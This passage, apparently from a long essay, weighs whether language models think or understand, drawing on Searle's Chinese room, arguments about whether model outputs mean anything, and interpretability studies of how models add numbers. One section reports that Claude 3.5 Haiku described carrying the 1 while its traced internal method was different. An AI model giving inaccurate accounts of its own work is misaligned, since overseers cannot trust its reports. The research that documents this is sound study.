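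Levesque also concedes a point that helps Searle. The person who memorizes Book B need not realize that he is adding, or even that the marks stand for numbers, and the book could replace the digits with unfamiliar shapes. Levesque compares him to Bob, who speaks French without knowing that it is Alice's first language, and so can speak Alice's first language without knowing that he can. But Bob understands French. A person who has learned Book B in unfamiliar shapes could not use it to find the total number of apples in two baskets of 36 and 59, because he would not know which shapes to write down. He has the right procedure but does not know what the symbols mean, which is exactly the situation Searle describes.

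The two sides may therefore agree on the facts about the summation room. Levesque says that the person can add, and Searle can say the same in the sense in which his adding machine can calculate. At the start of his paper, Levesque declines to distinguish between knowing how to speak a language, understanding what someone says and being intelligent. Such distinctions are easy to overlook with addition, because counting and calculating may be nearly all that knowing what a numeral means involves. A few more pages on how to count apples would give the person most of what he lacks, whereas more rules about Chinese symbols would not enable him to pick out a hamburger.

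Levesque's argument carries over better to the parts of language that resemble arithmetic. A man who had memorized Searle's book could produce the Chinese for "he didn't eat it" after a story about a burnt hamburger, and do as well with stories he had never seen. He would have mastered many relations between Chinese words. Searle says the man still understands no Chinese, because he cannot connect any of the words with things. That judgement fits a beginner who has memorized a few rules, but it is harder to accept for someone following a procedure that handles every inference a Chinese speaker would make, particularly since people learn many words only through their relations to other words.

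### The causal powers of the brain

If Searle is right, the human brain differs in kind from both the calculator and the language model, even though the language model can do far more than the calculator. He wrote that a computer's understanding is not "partial or incomplete; it is zero". He therefore rejects the gradient argument at its first step, because in his view the calculator has no understanding for a language model to increase.

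Searle believed that machines can think. He regarded the brain as one, and he expected that an artificial machine with sufficiently similar nerve cells would think too. He also accepted that brains run programs, because he believed that everything can be described as running some program. He denied only that running the right program is enough to make something think. According to Searle, the brain also has the causal power to produce intentionality.

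Searle said very little about what this power is. He compared it to lactation and photosynthesis, which depend on particular chemical processes. A computer simulation of lactation produces no milk. He allowed that Martians might have minds with a different chemistry, and considered this a question for experiment, like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll. In his abstract, he stated that any mechanism capable of producing intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, which he called a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce it. The term "causal powers" thus refers to whatever produces intentionality, and it doesn't help us decide whether an unfamiliar system has those powers.

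Searle dismissed stones, wind and water pipes as "the wrong kind of stuff", and pointed out that they could run any program a computer runs. If the pipes understand nothing, then running the program cannot be what gives a computer understanding. Computer chips might still have the powers that understanding requires, for some other reason. Searle gave no experimental evidence that they don't, though nobody has offered a reason to think that they do. A chip running a calculator program might have these powers too, so they would not favour the language model over the calculator.

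Searle's comparison with milk also assumes that understanding, like milk, depends on a particular material. His opponents think it depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, as arithmetic does. A computer that simulates a cow produces no milk, but a laptop that simulates a calculator produces a sum as useful as the calculator's. Pinker attributed the brain's causal powers to the pattern of connections between its cells. The philosopher Margaret Boden argued similarly that the brain's chemistry matters to psychology only because of the information it carries.

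David Chalmers parodied the argument from syntax, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. In the parody, recipes are purely formal, cakes are crumbly, and form is not enough for crumbliness, so nobody could make a cake by carrying out a recipe. This ignores what happens when someone carries the recipe out. A running computer is likewise a physical system, with currents that have real effects. Searle replied to this sort of point that running a program adds only the power to produce the next set of symbols. One could object that following a recipe does more than that because it uses flour, and that a recipe run on water pipes would not make a cake either. The parody refutes the claim that programs cannot have important effects when they run, but Searle can still say that it matters what the computer is made of.

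The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn asked what would happen if surgeons gradually replaced a person's nerve cells with chips that responded to every input exactly as the cells had done. She would go on talking just as before, but Pylyshyn said that on Searle's view she would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Like other arguments from a series of small steps, this one does not prove that she still means what she says at the end. But it shows that anyone who accepts Searle's boundary must also accept that she could lose all understanding without any change in what she says, and that nobody could detect the loss without first knowing which powers to look for.

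### Whether a language model's words mean anything

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about language models without relying on biology. It argues that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a baseball bat, and everyone else can see this and assumes that is what she means. Most people would judge that what Sita said was false. Her words were about an animal because she meant an animal, even though her listeners had a better interpretation available. Pronouns can be ambiguous in the same way. In "Sita saw Maya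 from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," the glasses could be on either woman and belong to either, and the correct reading depends only on the speaker's intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and countless possible languages could use them differently, so a speaker has to be using one language rather than another.

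They require only modest intentions. Sita needs a concept of the animal that corresponds to the word "bat", and a belief containing that concept must lead her to speak. She does not have to think about conventions or be able to describe what she is doing. A child could meet this standard, and so could a machine with the right kind of concepts.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that language models fail it. Text is divided into tokens for efficiency, so the tokens need not match units of meaning, and the model receives only numbers that identify them. The same type of network can learn from images, brain scans or protein structures, and it cannot determine from its numbers which of these they represent. Its training rewards predicting tokens, so any intention it had would be to predict the next one. Finally, it often picks its next token partly at random, and may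 answer the same question inconsistently.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that readers supply the meaning of a model's output themselves. They borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail in the shape of a sentence. Someone who reads the trail as English is pretending, perhaps without noticing, that an English speaker produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning" and agree that it can be useful, since people can learn facts from a model's output by interpreting it in the most informative way. On this view, a model that produces "36 + 59 = 95" has stated nothing, true or false. A calculator might come closer to stating something, because its designers decided what each figure on the display stands for, while nobody decided what each of a model's sentences would mean.

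The strongest reply comes from the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen, who argue that a model learns from words people have already used to talk about things, and that this history gives the words their reference. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing true about Peano. Her claim is still a false one about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who used it for him. If Lucy can refer to Peano with so little knowledge, a model that acquired the name from similar texts may be able to as well. The ant cannot, because its trail has no connection with anyone's use of English.

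Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Kripke's point that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention must be very slight, since many speakers could not put it into words, and that they know of no clear argument that a model lacks it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that even a slight intention requires a concept that explains the use of the word, and they deny that anything in a model could play this role.

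Their case therefore depends on what models contain, and one of their claims about this is misleading. They say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. That is true only of the list of numbers the model starts with. The revisions that Keller and Eisenmann describe then produce different internal states for a bat in a cave and a bat in a baseball game. This removes the objection that nothing in the model distinguishes the two meanings, although it does not establish that those states are concepts of bats.

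Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English\*, with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its speakers wrote exactly the same texts as English speakers, training on those texts would produce the same model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that models do not respond to meaning. But people write that bats fly at night because bats do fly at night. If "bat" had meant a kind of fish, people would have written different sentences, and a model trained on them would have turned out differently. The example keeps the texts the same only by removing the connection between what words mean and what people write, so it does not show that models are insensitive to meaning when that connection holds.

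A thermometer responds to temperature without having any thoughts about it, which also shows the limits of this reply. A model's states might likewise depend on the meanings of words, through the texts people write, without amounting to concepts. But a model whose sentences had no meaning of their own might still think, as Hauser's cat does without saying anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument counts against thought as well as meaningful speech only if they are right that models have no concepts. Their evidence for this is mainly about the tokens a model receives, how it learns and how it selects its output, with little about the processing between input and output.

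## How a language model adds two numbers

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks. They have studied how a language model gets from input to output most closely for short sums. Their work can show whether a model that answers 95 retrieved the answer or calculated it.

### From text to the next token

Many models treat a short number as a single token. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with about 8 billion adjustable values, has a token for each whole number from 0 to 999. The text "36+59=" therefore consists of four tokens, and the model never receives the 3 and the 6 as separate digits.

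Each token's list of numbers, or vector, has several thousand entries and passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between vectors. In this sum, they bring information about 36 and 59 to the vector at the equals sign. Other layers, called multilayer perceptrons, process each vector separately using thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the vector and adds a second, fixed pattern to it, scaled by the strength of the response.

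After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the equals sign to score every possible next token, and these scores determine the tokens' probabilities. The model produces both digits of 95 in one pass through the layers, so it can't write down the 5 first and then carry the 1.

### The route from 36 + 59 to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute network that roughly reproduces the work of the model's neurons with 30 million "features". Each feature is active in relatively few contexts and often has a recognizable meaning. To find the features involved in addition, they recorded feature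 activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

They found two paths that run side by side:

- *Size:* features that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- *Last digit:* features that respond to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for a sum ending in 5.

Together the two results identify 95. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so 95 is the only one within five of 92, and the estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer. A pocket calculator carries a 1 from the units to the tens, but this method has no separate step for carrying. The size path estimates the whole sum, units included, so its estimate already includes the carry.

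The team checked the paths by suppressing features inside the model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, and when they suppressed those for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. Both answers had the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. These results support the claim that separate parts of the model handle the size and the last digit, although they don't explain why the wrong digits were 8 and 1.

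The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no plus sign. One example is a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, again a sum of numbers ending in 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given (4 + 5) × 3 in code, it worked out 9 internally and then produced 27.

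Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples reveal only a small part of what the model does. The interventions show that the two paths contribute to the answer, but other processes may contribute too.

### The model's mistaken account

The researchers also asked the model, in ordinary English, to add 36 and 59, and then to explain briefly how it got the answer. It described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. But when they traced how it had produced this answer, they found the same features as before, so the change of wording had not made it switch to carrying.

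Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying. Its method of adding developed as training adjusted its values to improve its predictions, and nothing in that process required the method to match the explanation.

The model may still have added the numbers, even though its account of how it did so is false. A true account wouldn't have shown that it added them, because a model that had only memorized "36 + 59 = 95" could have given the same textbook explanation. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of what the method is.

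### Many partial rules

An earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), found that models combine several rough methods. It examined Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3 using activation patching, in which researchers record part of a model's internal state on one problem and insert it while the model works on another. If the answer changes, that part helps determine the answer.

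In this way they identified a set of components that, by their measure, accounted for 96% of the models' performance on the four basic operations. In each of the smaller Llama model's later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, made most of the layer's contribution to the answer. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules, which they called heuristics. One neuron, for example, was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others responded to an even first number or to a particular remainder.

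A few rules together can give an answer that none of them gives alone. Suppose one rule favours answers from 90 to 99, another favours odd numbers and a third favours multiples of 5. Only 95 satisfies all three. In the model, each rule slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and the model gives the answer with the highest total.

To test this explanation, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Other rules still favoured the right answer, so accuracy did not fall to zero. When the researchers switched off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem, accuracy fell much further.

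The same mechanism explains some of the models' mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems a model got wrong had more rules covering them, on average, than the problems it got right, though they had expected fewer. Those rules didn't favor the right answer strongly enough. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or plain memorization. They acknowledge that they chose the categories of rules themselves, so the models may divide up the work differently.

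### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in the process. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and began with how the models represent a single number. They found that a model's vector for a number *a* contains a part that grows steadily with *a* and several parts that repeat, like the hands of clocks running at different speeds. For a clock that repeats every *T* numbers, the position of the hand is

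cos(2π*a* / *T*), sin(2π*a* / *T*).

The main clocks repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The researchers call the whole pattern a generalized helix because a point that goes round a circle while moving steadily in one direction traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

A model can add two numbers by adding their turns on each clock. Whole turns make no difference, because they bring the hand back to where it started:

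| Clock repeats every | Turn for 36 | Turn for 59 | Position of the sum | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | The answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | The answer ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | The last two digits are 95 |

The clock that repeats every 100 numbers would be enough on its own if the model could read it perfectly. But 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart on that clock, so a small error could turn one into the other. The clock that repeats every 2 numbers helps separate them because it puts them on opposite sides.

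To test whether the models use this pattern, the researchers gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and inserted the internal state for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the right answer's score by 8.34 points. Inserting only the helix, which they describe with nine quantities, raised it by up to 7.21 points, or 86% as much. Inserting a smooth curve with a similar number of quantities but no clocks raised it by only 3.09 points.

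The accuracy of the three models varied widely. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not find the exact operation that turns the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. They suspect that the models use identities from trigonometry, such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models. The researchers acknowledge that a model may use the clock method together with other methods.

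### Twenty-eight neurons

More recent work has located part of the clock mechanism in individual neurons. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer. The neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and each group computes the sum's position on its own clock. Switching off all 28 reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%. When the researchers kept these 28 and switched off all the other neurons in the layer, accuracy fell only to 86%.

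Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. With only those two switched off, the model gave more probability to numbers next to the right answer, as the clock explanation predicts.

The model also uses the same neurons to work out dates and times. When asked which month comes six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February. The researchers confirmed this by taking the internal state from questions about months and inserting it into ordinary sums. In over 60% of cases the model then produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100. The model therefore reuses its method for ordinary numbers rather than counting round a circle of twelve, even though earlier studies had found that models arrange the months in a circle.

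These results confirm that models use repeating patterns to add, and they make the "bag of heuristics" look more organized than the name implies. Feucht and colleagues warn that the exact mechanism may be specific to Llama 3.1 8B. They also think they missed some neurons that handle large sums.

Researchers can also check how a model calculates by studying its mistakes, without looking inside the network. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several small models 16,991 multiplications. When small models in the Qwen family got one of the last digits wrong, they usually still got right whether it was odd or even. We would expect this if a model tracks whether a digit is odd or even separately from its exact value, though the test used multiplication rather than addition.

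### Between looking up and calculating

The evidence counts strongly against the idea that these models look up whole answers to two-digit sums in something like an addition table. If they did, they would have no use for neurons that work out only whether the answer is odd, and replacing the feature for 6 and 9 would not change the date a model gives for a journal article. A model may still have memorized a few common sums, which the methods used so far could have missed.

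Recall is part of the process, as it is when a child adds. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have stored the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. It then combines that fact with a separate estimate of the sum.

Whether the whole process counts as an algorithm depends partly on the definition. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the clock method an algorithm, but Nikankin and colleagues reserve the word for a procedure that works reliably on every input. If an algorithm is any procedure that applies the same steps to different numbers, the models run one, or several at once. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes what researchers have found as "an interacting plurality" rather than a single self-contained mechanism.

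The calculator's circuit is exact, and it passes Levesque's test of real adding because engineers can easily extend it to longer numbers. The models' one-pass method does badly on that test because clocks that repeat every 100 numbers, on their own, give the same reading for 95 and 195.

This weakness is not inherent to neural networks. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small network of the same general type only to add whole numbers. They checked its internal procedure, including the rare cases, and found no way it would fail. A general language model learns addition as one of many skills that help it predict text, and training rewards a method that is usually right.

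The general models are therefore best described as calculating short sums by combining approximate results with small stored facts. This makes them more like the calculator than the giant table, although they reach 95 by a different method from the calculator's.

### Longer numbers

An answer too long for one token requires a different approach. The model writes it from left to right, but carries travel from right to left. For example:

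44,444 + 55,555 = 99,999

44,444 + 55,556 = 100,000

Changing the last column by one changes every digit of the answer. The model therefore has to work out the last column before it can reliably give the first digit, and a rough estimate is not precise enough to distinguish two totals that differ by 1.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested addition in models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They set 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Every model that worked without a calculating tool became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most made an appreciable number of mistakes at 20 digits. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

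Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one kind, the model lines up the numbers wrongly, for example by adding 555,555 and 123,456 as if the first number had an extra zero on the end. GPT-5, which divides long numbers into tokens of three digits, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that no shorter token was left over.

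The other kind is a wrong decision about a carry where the column adds up to 9 or 10, just below or just above the point at which a carry is needed. The researchers found that a model often behaves as if it had a fixed chance *p* of getting each of these close cases wrong. With *n* close cases, its chance of a correct answer is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

About one column in five is a close case. If *p*, the chance that the model gets a close case wrong, were 2%, it would get about 92% of 20-digit sums right, but only 67% of 100-digit sums. The models get some sums with a carry wrong and similar ones right, unlike a calculator that has lost its carrying circuit, which would get them all wrong.

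Without written working, multiplication gets harder at far fewer digits than addition does. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested solved over 90% of three-digit multiplications when told to give only the number, but that even the leading models could not do five-digit multiplication this way.

Writing out the steps helps because each token the model writes becomes part of its input. The model can add one column, write down the digit and the carry, and use both in the next step, so it only ever has to do a short sum. A model that works this way uses the schoolbook method, which Claude 3.5 Haiku had not used even though its explanation described that method.

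A model that writes out its working still has to get every step right, as *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out. If it adds each column correctly 99.9% of the time, it will get a 100-digit sum right only about 90% of the time. Written working also takes a lot of computation. In tests reported in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), ordinary additions averaged 2,702 tokens per attempt. If a model uses 100 billion adjustable values for each token, a single sum of that length takes more than 500 trillion additions and multiplications.

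A model may also change its method as the numbers get longer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a formula for how accuracy should fall with length if a model uses the same method at every length. Gemini Flash and DeepSeek followed the formula, but Gemini Pro's errors were erratic. When the researchers made Gemini Pro split the numbers into digits and write out every step of a prescribed procedure, its accuracy followed the formula too. They suggest that without this procedure, Gemini Pro chooses different methods for different lengths.

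### A model that uses a calculator

Developers can avoid most of these errors by letting a model run computer programs. Bie and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with this ability. It usually wrote a short program in the language Python to do the sum, and it was far more accurate on long numbers than the models without tools. For 36 + 59 the process would be:

1. The model reads the question and writes a line of code containing "36 + 59".
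2. Another program runs that line, and the circuits of a computer processor add the numbers.
3. The result returns to the model as text.
4. The model copies 95 into its answer.

The processor does the addition in the second step. The model might also have worked out 95 internally while writing the code, but the result in the third step does not depend on that. The experiment's remaining errors show that the two parts can fail separately. Sometimes the model did not use the tool. Other times it copied the tool's answer incorrectly, so the system gave a wrong answer even though the processor had added correctly.

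The processors that run a language model do billions of exact additions for every token, even when the token is the wrong answer to a sum, so these additions alone don't explain how the model adds two numbers. They combine the model's internal values, and none of them has to be 36 + 59. But when the model runs a Python program to find the sum, a processor does add the numbers in the question.

Rapaport said that he would still be adding if he knew only which keys to press on a calculator. By that standard, the model with the tool adds too, because it has the sum done and uses the result. If adding means carrying out the steps that produce the total, only the processor adds. People apply both standards to each other. An employer may care only whether a bookkeeper with a calculator gets the accounts right, while a teacher who wants to know whether a child can add takes the calculator away.

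A comparison of thinkers must therefore specify whether it includes tools such as Python. Access to Python makes the whole system much better at arithmetic without improving the model's own method of adding. In that system, the model recognizes that a question calls for addition and chooses the numbers, which a pocket calculator cannot do. In the journal article example, the model had to connect a volume number with a year before it could add anything, and Lindsey and colleagues leave how it did so to future research.

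## Whether language models think

A language model adds short numbers by a method of its own, but this does not settle whether it thinks, because a pocket calculator also adds and philosophers still dispute whether the calculator thinks. The model can also converse, translate and write programs, so critics cannot dismiss it for having only one ability. Anyone who denies that it thinks has to identify something else it lacks, and one candidate is rationality.

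### The argument from rationality

ChatGPT is a conversational program from the company OpenAI that runs on a language model. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue as follows:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are by nature rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.
3. Therefore ChatGPT does not think.

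The premises are consistent, though they seem contradictory, because each is only about what would follow if ChatGPT thought. If both are true, ChatGPT does not think, because nothing can be both rational and not rational.

The philosophers Joseph Gottlieb, Ethan Kemp and Matthew Trager examine the argument in *How LLMs Might Think*. Here, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its starting beliefs entail or support its conclusion. A thinker can therefore be rational despite the ordinary biases that psychologists find in people.

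Stoljar and Zhang defend the second premise, even though ChatGPT often gives correct answers, by arguing that any beliefs the model starts from would be about text. For example, it might believe that "95" very often follows "36 + 59 =" and conclude that 36 and 59 make 95, which would confuse a fact about numerals with a fact about numbers. If the conclusion is also about numerals, the inference may be correct, but then the model is thinking only about tokens.

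This premise is open to doubt. What people write is often good evidence of what is true, and someone who knew no arithmetic could reasonably trust a sum that appeared in a thousand textbooks. Researchers who traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku also found internal features that respond to numbers in both sums and journal citations, so the model's states do not simply record which token follows which. Keller and Eisenmann describe another experiment, in which researchers trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using only the internal states of Llama 3 8B, and it was 94% accurate. Such states may not be beliefs, but they carry information about more than the frequency of words.

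To support the first premise, Stoljar and Zhang ask us to imagine someone whose supposed beliefs never support their supposed conclusions. They think it would be better to say that this individual does not think at all than to call them a wildly irrational thinker.

### Why a bad inference is still an inference

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that whatever is irrational must think. To be irrational is to make incorrect inferences, an incorrect inference is still an inference, and inferring is a kind of thinking. The word "incorrect" doesn't cancel the noun it modifies, as "decoy" does in "decoy duck". A child who forgets to carry and writes 85 for 36 + 59 has still reasoned, though badly.

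They check this against three very different theories of inference:

- *Paul Boghossian* holds that a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion. People can be wrong about this, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent is still seeing the stick.
- *Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum* hold that an inference follows a formal rule built into the mind. The rule could be a bad one, such as concluding that it rained because the street is wet and rain makes streets wet.
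- *Cameron Buckner* holds that an inference can consist in judging a situation to be like earlier ones. Some lions have learned that they can safely attack a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness that misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked has still made an inference.

The reply shows that thinking does not require reasoning well. It is less effective against the case Stoljar and Zhang describe, in which the system never responds correctly to its evidence. The child's 85 looks like bad addition because the child gets other sums right and the mistake has a recognizable cause. If all the child's answers were unrelated to the questions, the teacher would suspect the child was guessing. Similarly, even though bad inferences are inferences, we need a reason to think that a system is making any.

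"Not rational" can mean irrational, like a person who reasons badly, or arational, like a stone, to which standards of reasoning do not apply. Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that a language model might be arational and still think. Its thoughts, if it has any, might follow one another by association.

### Association and inference

In inferential thinking, one thought gives a reason for the next, as when someone concludes from last night's rain that the ground is wet. In associative thinking, one thought brings up another through a stored link, without supporting it. The word "salt" may make someone think of pepper, but the thought of salt gives them no reason to believe anything about pepper. People ordinarily use the word "thinking" for both.

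Gottlieb and colleagues propose testing whether a transition is associative by looking at what can change it. In an example they borrow from Mandelbaum, someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomits. The smell may keep causing nausea even after the person learns that the fish had been poisoned and that lutefisk itself was not to blame. An association like this does not respond to reasons, but two kinds of conditioning can change it. In extinction, the two things stop occurring together, as when a bell rings many times without food and a dog stops salivating. In counterconditioning, one of them is paired with something of the opposite value, such as a shock each time a dog tries to leave the yard. If only conditioning can directly change a transition, the transition is probably associative.

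They apply the test to four ways of changing what a trained model does:

- *More training on text.* Suppose that a toy model has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After training on the whole of Wikipedia, it no longer continues "sleep" with "furiously". This resembles extinction.
- *Training on human ratings.* A model that tells users their questions are stupid gets low scores until it stops. This resembles counterconditioning.
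- *Changing the temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses among likely tokens. This alters every response at once, so it doesn't act directly on any particular transition.
- *Conversation.* A user can tell the model something that counts against its answer.

Conversation is the difficult case, because it looks like giving the model a reason.

### A correction in conversation

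Suppose a model gives 85 as the sum of 36 and 59. The user points out that 6 and 9 make 15, so there is a 1 to carry, and the model changes its answer to 95. This correction doesn't look like conditioning, since it takes one sentence and no retraining. Models can also pick up a rule from examples within a conversation. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can answer that 4 goes with 9, which fits the rule *y* = 2*x* + 1.

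Gottlieb and colleagues accept that this looks like learning, and not much like learning by association. They nevertheless deny that it shows the model responding to a reason:

1. A thinker can act for a reason only if it believes that reason.
2. If a language model has beliefs, it stores them in its weights, the adjustable values that training sets.
3. A conversation does not change the weights.
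4. Therefore the model cannot come to believe what the user tells it, and the user's remark cannot be its reason for changing the answer.

Because the model's weights stay fixed, it may answer 85 again in a new conversation that doesn't include the correction.

The argument is weakest at its second step. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs, and a passing judgement needs no permanent storage. The model's weights stay the same during a conversation, but its internal vectors change, and the user's correction affects them for as long as it remains in the text. Some people with severe amnesia cannot form lasting memories, yet they can follow a short argument and change an answer because of it. By Hauser's rule of equal application, if the lack of a lasting change shows that the model did not respond to a reason, it shows the same about the amnesic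 person.

The correction alone does not prove that the model responded to a reason either, because it may have given way to the user's insistence. A better experiment would vary the quality of the reason. After the model answers 95, the user could say that 59 is a prime number, so the answer must be 85. A model that gives way to this as readily as to the point about carrying is responding to pressure. If it instead changes its answer only for the good reason, and later in the conversation carries correctly in 47 + 28, it would be sensitive to what the user said in a way that nausea at the smell of fish is not.

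The test also assumes that how people change a transition shows what kind of transition it is. But a teacher may drill a child with ticks and crosses until the child carries correctly, and the child still learns a rule. Similarly, the small network that Quirke, Neo and Barez studied learned an exact procedure for addition through repeated correction. Training that resembles conditioning can therefore produce something other than associations.

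If Gottlieb and colleagues are right, people make inferences and language models do not. That would be a difference in kind, though both would still think associatively. A calculator's adding circuit follows a built-in rule that depends only on the form of the digits, so on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory, its operation is closer to inference than any associative process is. But the theory counts only transitions between mental states as inferences, and a calculator may not have mental states. If it did, it would infer while the language model only associated, and the gradient argument's ranking of the two machines would be wrong, at least for this ability.

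### Puzzles that get longer

Developers have trained some models, known as reasoning models, to write out long working before they answer. In June 2025 a team at Apple tested whether this working amounts to a general ability to solve problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules:

- *Tower of Hanoi:* move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
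- *Checker Jumping:* swap the positions of red and blue counters in a row with one empty space.
- *River Crossing:* take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- *Blocks World:* rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers compared reasoning models, which write out long working, with ordinary models, which don't, using versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and of DeepSeek's models. They ran each model 25 times on each puzzle, and a simulator checked every move. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

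The reasoning models also began to write less working near the point of collapse as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of room left. When given the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at about the same number of disks, even though they only had to carry out the steps.

The Tower of Hanoi needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the test therefore measured how much a model could write without a slip. (Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) He estimated 10 tokens for each move. The last column of the table gives the chance of a perfect list if a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time:

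| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |

A small, constant error rate can thus look like a sudden loss of ability, but it does not fully explain these results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the puzzles with 5 disks, but almost none of the solutions it tried in its working were right from 8 disks upwards. Based on the table, we would expect about three in four to be right at 8 disks. The model also made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with 10 disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. A constant error rate would not make it fail sooner on the longer puzzle.

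The output limit does not explain the collapse either. The models could write 64,000 tokens, enough for 12 disks, but they failed well before that. Lawsen suggests that they chose to stop early, and cites one that wrote it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. Stopping early may explain some unfinished lists of moves, but not illegal moves.

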